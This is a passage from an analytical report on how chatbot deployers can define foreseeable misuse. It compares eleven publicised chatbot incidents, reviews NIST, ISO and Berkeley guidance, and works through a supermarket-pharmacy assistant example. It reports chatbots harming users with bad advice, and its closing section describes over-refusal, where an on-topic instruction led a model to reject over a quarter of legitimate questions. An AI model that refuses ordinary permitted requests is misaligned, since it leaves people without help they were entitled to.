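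Rane would let a company rebut the presumptions by having independent testers try a representative sample of the ways people actually use its system, but this remedy needs adjusting because such a sample would include too few dangerous situations. It would need about 2,000 randomly chosen users to have a 95% chance of including even one of the 0.15% who are in crisis, and a single conversation with that person would show very little. Independent testers should include far more of the dangerous situations than a representative sample would, and report those results separately.

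## What the cases share and how a deployer can write the boundary

Tests, logs and incident records are most useful to a deployer that has already decided which uses to look for. The table below applies the five questions to eleven chatbot cases. The accounts of the Winters, Raine and Setzer cases rest largely on allegations that no court has tested.

| Case | Stated use | Type of use | Earlier evidence | Control within reach | Would the method have listed it? |
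|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada: wrong refund rule | Customer support | Correct use; malfunction | The airline's own page contradicted the chatbot | Show the policy page's wording | Yes |
| Pak'nSave: poisonous recipes | Recipes from food at home, for adults | Foreseeable misuse | The company's own rules against non-food items | A fixed list of ingredients | Yes |
| Chevrolet of Watsonville: one-dollar car | Sales and service questions | Foreseeable misuse | Pranks on Pak'nSave's bot four months earlier | Let only salespeople make offers | Yes |
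| BMW Toronto: mistaken offer | Dealing with people who want to sell a car | Correct use; malfunction | The Air Canada ruling and the policy that Cursor's chatbot invented | Leave the price to a salesperson | Yes, but perhaps not the cause of the error |
| Tessa: weight-loss advice | Support for people struggling with eating disorders | Correct use; malfunction | A complaint seven months earlier | Keep to the prewritten conversations | Yes |
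| Kumma: matches and sexual talk | A companion for children and adults | Correct use or, at worst, foreseeable misuse; malfunction | OpenAI's warning about long conversations | Another model, a stricter filter or a shorter memory | Yes, but not the particular role plays |
| ChatGPT: sodium bromide | General assistant, no substitute for professional advice | Unknown without the conversation | No similar case on record | Ask whether the user plans to eat the substance | Yes, but not bromide itself |
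| ChatGPT: Winters | General assistant, diagnosis excluded | Foreseeable misuse; malfunction | No public warning yet about long conversations | Recommend a doctor as firmly each time | Yes |
| ChatGPT: Raine | General assistant, self-harm excluded | Correct use, later foreseeable misuse at most; malfunction | Garcia's lawsuit six months earlier | Parental controls, or transfer to a trained person | Yes, though the slow change was easy to miss |
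| Character.AI: Setzer | A companion for users aged 13 and over | Correct use; malfunction | A report of a death linked to another companion app | Restrict open-ended chat to adults | Yes |
| Grok: sexualised images | Creative images, with pornographic images of real people prohibited | Foreseeable misuse; some malfunction | A report of the same misuse seven months earlier | Let people edit only photos they posted | Yes, if the team considered the people in the photos |

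### How much of it was misuse

In four of the cases, people used the product correctly. They were the customers of Air Canada and BMW Toronto, the woman who tested Tessa and, if his mother's allegations are true, Sewell Setzer. Adam Raine's use was correct at first, and a child who asks a toy bear where the matches are is also using it correctly. Users clearly misused the product in only three cases: the recipe bot, the one-dollar car and Grok. Winters probably misused it too, since OpenAI's terms excluded diagnosis. Nobody can classify the bromide case without seeing the conversation, but none of the other ten was abnormal use, because in each the company still had a reasonable control available.

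In eight of the eleven cases, a company pointed to the user's conduct or to terms that discouraged it. In two of those eight, Air Canada and Tessa, users had used the product for its intended purpose.

The eleven cases are well known because something went wrong and somebody wrote about it, so they can't show how common each type of use is. They do show that a company's first account of an incident is a poor guide to whether anyone misused the product.

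### Warnings before the harm

In eight cases, some evidence of similar trouble existed beforehand, but its strength varied a lot. Journalists had already reported the same misuse of Grok itself, while the evidence for Character Technologies was one newspaper report about another company's app. Many other companies presumably had similar warnings and no serious incident, so the warnings don't prove that harm was likely.

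The other three cases are Air Canada, the bromide poisoning and Winters. Nobody appears to have reported a similar failure before them, but each began with an ordinary request, about a refund rule, a salt substitute and a worrying symptom respectively. A deployer that only collected past incidents would have missed all three, so it also has to think about what its audience needs.

### Who held the controls

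Every company had at least one control available, and several applied one within days or weeks of the publicity. The most promising controls changed what the product could do. Warnings to users were less useful, partly because many users were doing nothing wrong and others already knew the rules.

Different parties held the controls, however. FoloToy could change Kumma's model, but only OpenAI could cut off FoloToy's access. Cass had added Tessa's new feature, while NEDA knew why diet advice was dangerous. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children, also gives three example cases in which the failures arose at different points, different parties could have stopped them, and no single intervention would have covered all three.

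An available control might still have failed. Parental controls could have alerted Adam Raine's parents, or he could have found a way around them.

### Where the device method works and where it fails

The use specification carries over well to chatbots. Once NEDA had written down that its users had eating disorders, an ordinary diet tip counted as a hazard. The deployer only has to add people who don't use the product but could be affected by it, such as the women in Grok's images. Ranking scenarios by severity also carries over, because it puts misstating a refund rule above agreeing to sell a car for one dollar. Surveillance after launch may work better for chatbots than for devices, because every request passes through the deployer's software, whereas the maker of a glucose meter hears mainly from people who complain.

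The method is hard to apply to open-ended use because a chatbot has no fixed list of tasks. A deployer can list its users' needs instead, but can never confirm that the list is complete.

Changes to the model are another problem. A device's final test remains valid as long as the device stays the same, but Allmendinger and colleagues point out that AI providers can change their systems without notifying deployers. A chatbot's test result should therefore carry a date and a model version, and the deployer should stop relying on it when the test is too old or the version is no longer current.

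The method is weakest on harm that builds up over many conversations, because an hour-long test won't show it. Incident records also help less here. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* warns that reports favour acute events with legal or media interest over harm that accumulates slowly or in private. A deployer has to deliberately write scenarios for slow harm and state how long each one lasts.

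### What published guidance offers

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary advice that covers much of this work. The generative AI profile of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) suggests that organisations plan for "foreseeable misuse, abuse, and off-label use", consider known incidents, and define which queries a product should refuse. It also suggests that they involve users in tests that include crisis situations and make supplier contracts clear about changes to the system.

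The NIST profile addresses off-purpose requests fairly directly by suggesting that organisations set up a warning system to detect when people use a product in a new domain where earlier assumptions may no longer hold. A recipe service could do this by counting questions about illness. But NIST gives no test for deciding which misuses are foreseeable, so two companies could follow the profile carefully and produce very different lists.

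Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote a more demanding profile, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025). They tell developers to identify reasonably foreseeable uses, misuses and abuses beyond any originally intended purpose. They recommend a team that includes marketing and sales staff as well as engineers and lawyers. Including marketing staff is sensible because they know what the company's advertisements have promised.

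For deployers, the most useful principle from Barrett and colleagues is that an organisation should take on a task if it has enough information or capability to act constructively, or substantially more than others in the supply chain. Under this principle, NEDA was responsible for identifying calorie targets as a hazard and Cass for testing the new feature. However, Barrett and colleagues write mainly for developers of the largest models, and their examples of misuse include disinformation and weapons, so a shop will find little about its own customers. In February 2026 the same centre published a further profile for AI agents, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026).

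ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard on assessing the impact of AI systems, is closer to a deployer's needs. It is intended for organisations that develop, provide or use AI (ISO/IEC, 2025). The template in Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42005* (2025) has separate headings for intended uses, for unintended uses, and for failures and reasonably foreseeable misuse. A deployer can write the boundary under these headings but still has to decide where it should be.

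Some other documents use "misuse" more narrowly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the word for deliberate harm. NIST's draft guidelines on misuse of the most capable models cover only risks to public safety and national security. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), an American non-profit, called this scope understandable but observed that the draft does not help developers prevent unlawful discrimination. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, is closer to ISO's definition because it counts cases where users misuse a system without knowing it, or go outside its scope, among unintentional harms.

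The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, not to the products that other companies build on those models. But these providers agree to consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, what software others may build their models into.

Little of this guidance helps a company that buys its model from someone else. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says that risk managers need to determine unintended uses and foreseeable misuses, but finds limited practical guidance on drawing boundaries for systems that combine parts from several vendors.

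### A procedure for writing the boundary

The following procedure is one way to fill that gap. It draws on the device standards, the published guidance and the eleven cases, but no standards body has adopted it and nobody has tested whether it prevents harm.

1. Describe the product. Record who will use it, who else it could affect, and which model and version it runs on. Take the stated use from the advertising and screens as well as the terms.

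2. Collect possible scenarios, each with a user's goal, state and reliance on the reply. Ask staff who deal with customers, and include some scenarios that develop over weeks.

3. List a scenario if it meets at least one of three tests. The precedent test asks whether it has occurred in a comparable product, meaning one with similar users and a similar kind of request. The need test asks whether it follows from something the audience predictably needs. The presentation test asks whether the product's name, design or advertising invites it. Keep the rejected scenarios in a separate list, with reasons.

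4. Rank the listed scenarios by the harm that could follow if someone acted on the reply. Among equally severe scenarios, start with those that leave the least time to correct a mistake.

5. Assign each scenario a control and a named person to look after it. Prefer design to added protection, and added protection to information. Decide what test result would show that the control works.

6. Date the evidence. Record when each piece became public or reached the company, and don't change the entry after an incident.

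7. Set triggers for review, such as a new model, a new audience, a new advertising campaign or an incident in a comparable product. Also set a date for a review if nothing else happens.

Published catalogues can help deployers collect scenarios. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) provides one that works as a checklist for general-purpose AI. The paper warns that the catalogue is not exhaustive and that safety engineers always assume people will overlook something.

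Dates need particular care because incidents can take a long time to reach the databases. In the study by Allmendinger and colleagues, the delay exceeded 485 days for a quarter of the incidents that had both dates recorded. If a deployer recorded only when the harm began, it would seem to have ignored evidence that nobody had yet published.

### A supermarket pharmacy's assistant

Suppose a British supermarket puts a chatbot on its pharmacy's website, using a model from another company. The terms of use limit the chatbot to opening hours, prescription status and general information about medicines the pharmacy sells, but the supermarket advertises it with the line "Ask about anything on our shelves". The users include parents, carers and older people who take several medicines, and the chatbot could also affect the children and patients they ask about.

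The pharmacy might list the first seven scenarios below and leave out the last.

| Scenario | Reason and date of evidence | Severity | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A parent says a child has swallowed tablets | Need: known to the pharmacists before launch | Severe, within hours | A fixed emergency message instead of a generated reply |
| A suicidal customer asks what dose is dangerous | Precedent: OpenAI's estimate of users in crisis, October 2025 | Severe, within hours | A fixed crisis message and an offer to connect the customer to a trained person |
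| A customer on warfarin, a blood thinner, asks for a painkiller | Presentation: the advertisement, at launch | Severe, within days | Ask about other medicines, then pass the question to a pharmacist |
| A parent asks for a child's dose but doesn't say which bottle | Need and presentation: at launch | Severe if repeated for days | Ask for the product, then show the dose from its label |
| A customer asks about indigestion tablets for chest pain, and keeps asking for three weeks | Precedent: the Winters lawsuit, July 2026 (allegations only) | Severe, from the first day | Urgent medical advice every time, however often the customer returns |
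| A customer with an eating disorder asks about laxatives for losing weight | Precedent: Tessa, May 2023 | Severe, over weeks | No weight-loss advice; offer a private conversation with a pharmacist |
| A customer makes a wasted trip because the assistant said a prescription was ready | Precedent: the Air Canada ruling, February 2024 | Usually minor | Take the status directly from the pharmacy's records |
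| Left out: a hobby chemist asks for a design for a new sedative and a way to make it at home | Meets none of the three tests | Severe | The supplier's own safeguards |

The pharmacy leaves the chemist off its list even though the harm could be severe. A scenario must meet one of the tests to be listed, and severity then determines how high it ranks. The pharmacy has no record of such requests to shop assistants, its customers don't need new sedatives, and nothing on the website suggests that the assistant can design them. It should still ask the supplier whether the model refuses such requests, and add the scenario if a similar product answers such a request.

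The question about a child's dose shows why the details matter. In Britain, liquid paracetamol for children comes in two common strengths, 120 mg and 250 mg per 5 ml. The usual dose for a two-year-old is 180 mg, or 7.5 ml of the weaker liquid. A parent who is told "7.5 ml" but has the stronger bottle will give 375 mg, just over twice the usual dose. One such dose is unlikely to do much harm, but several a day for several days could damage the child's liver.

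This is a use error of omission, like the glucose reading without a unit. The assistant should ask which bottle the parent has and then show that product's label. If it skipped the question in one conversation in 50, the pharmacy would need about 150 test conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. A parent with a feverish child at 3 am won't write a careful prompt, so the tests should use many wordings, including short and misspelled ones.

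The slow scenario needs a different test, in which a tester describes the same chest pain on the first, tenth and twentieth days and checks whether the assistant's advice becomes weaker. The assistant shouldn't need a record of earlier visits to give the right advice, since chest pain can be an emergency on any day.

After launch, the pharmacy could start a review if three or more conversations in a monthly random sample of 300 concern a use that isn't on the list, or if even one nearly leads to severe harm. Selling weight-loss injections for the first time should also start a review, because it would change both the audience and what people ask.

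### The duty to assess and the duty to prevent

Putting a scenario on the list commits the pharmacy to assessing it, but not to preventing every instance. The assistant can't stop a customer from lying about their age or ignoring a clear warning. Gipiškis and colleagues separate finding the sources of a risk from deciding whether the risk is acceptable. They argue that the decision involves moral as well as technical judgement, and that under the EU's AI Act a safety team or its managers should not make the moral judgement alone.

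The duty to assess should be broad because assessing a scenario takes an hour or two. The duty to prevent has to depend on how severe the harm is, what a control would cost, and how much the control would hinder other users. If the pharmacy accepts a remaining risk, it should write down which controls it considered and why it rejected them, as Barrett and colleagues recommend. For some severe scenarios, no control will be good enough, and the pharmacy should leave the function out.

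The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to evaluate foreseeable misuse, but organisations that only use such a system mainly have to follow the instructions. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) concludes that the Act addresses misuse during deployment only indirectly and does not require these organisations to anticipate new malicious uses of autonomous agents. An organisation that only follows the instructions may comply with the Act and still miss a misuse that its own staff could have predicted.

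### If everything becomes foreseeable

A chatbot may eventually receive every kind of request, so a procedure based on foreseeability would end up listing everything if it defined "comparable" as loosely as the 24 risk types that Allmendinger and colleagues use. They found 972 occasions on which a company began to disclose a type of risk to investors, and in 98% of them another company had already had an incident of that type.

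The precedent test excludes much more if a precedent must involve a product with similar users and a similar kind of request. Tessa is a precedent for a pharmacy chatbot whose customer asks about laxatives, but not for every chatbot that gives bad advice. The pharmacy's list is also short because the pharmacy has a fairly specific audience.

The objection is much stronger for a general assistant. If a company tells everyone to ask about anything, the audience's needs include nearly every human need, and the presentation invites nearly every request. Ranking by severity makes the work manageable, but the list stays long because the company is selling a product for everything. The company can shorten it by promising less.

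### The effect of hindsight

Every entry in the last column of the table of cases begins with "yes". That should make readers suspicious, since the people who answered already knew what had happened. The procedure also draws on these same cases, so the fact that it catches them is only weak evidence that it would catch the next one.

Dated evidence reduces hindsight bias because a reviewer can check what was on record before the harm. But a reviewer who knows the outcome will still find the relevant warning more easily than a team that had hundreds of other reports to read. The need test is particularly vulnerable to this bias, since almost any request looks like a predictable need afterwards.

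In a fairer test, analysts would read descriptions of twenty products at launch, half of which later had a serious incident. Without knowing which half or looking anything up, they would write ranked lists of foreseeable misuses. Researchers could then record how many incidents appeared on the lists, how highly they ranked, and how many listed scenarios never occurred. Famous cases would be unsuitable because the analysts would recognise them. No study of this kind appears to exist, so claims that an incident was "obviously foreseeable" deserve some doubt unless a similar one was already on record.

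### Needless refusals

A longer list of misuses could lead a cautious company to block more questions, including legitimate ones. When Lei and colleagues told a Mistral model to stay on topic, it also refused more than a quarter of the legitimate questions.

A deployer can handle a listed scenario without simply refusing and ending the conversation. In the seven pharmacy scenarios, the assistant asks a question, shows a label, gives a fixed message or offers to connect the customer with a person. These controls cost more than a refusal, especially if a pharmacist has to be available at night, and some customers will find the extra questions annoying.

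Refusals can also cause harm. A parent who gets no answer about a dose may guess, or ask a general chatbot that doesn't know which products the pharmacy sells. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports that health organisations' caution about AI has already led consumers to use general-purpose systems as health tools by default. The pharmacy should therefore add needless refusal to its list of scenarios and test for it with a few hundred ordinary questions. If a new filter blocks "can I take this with food?", the pharmacy should fix the filter before launch.
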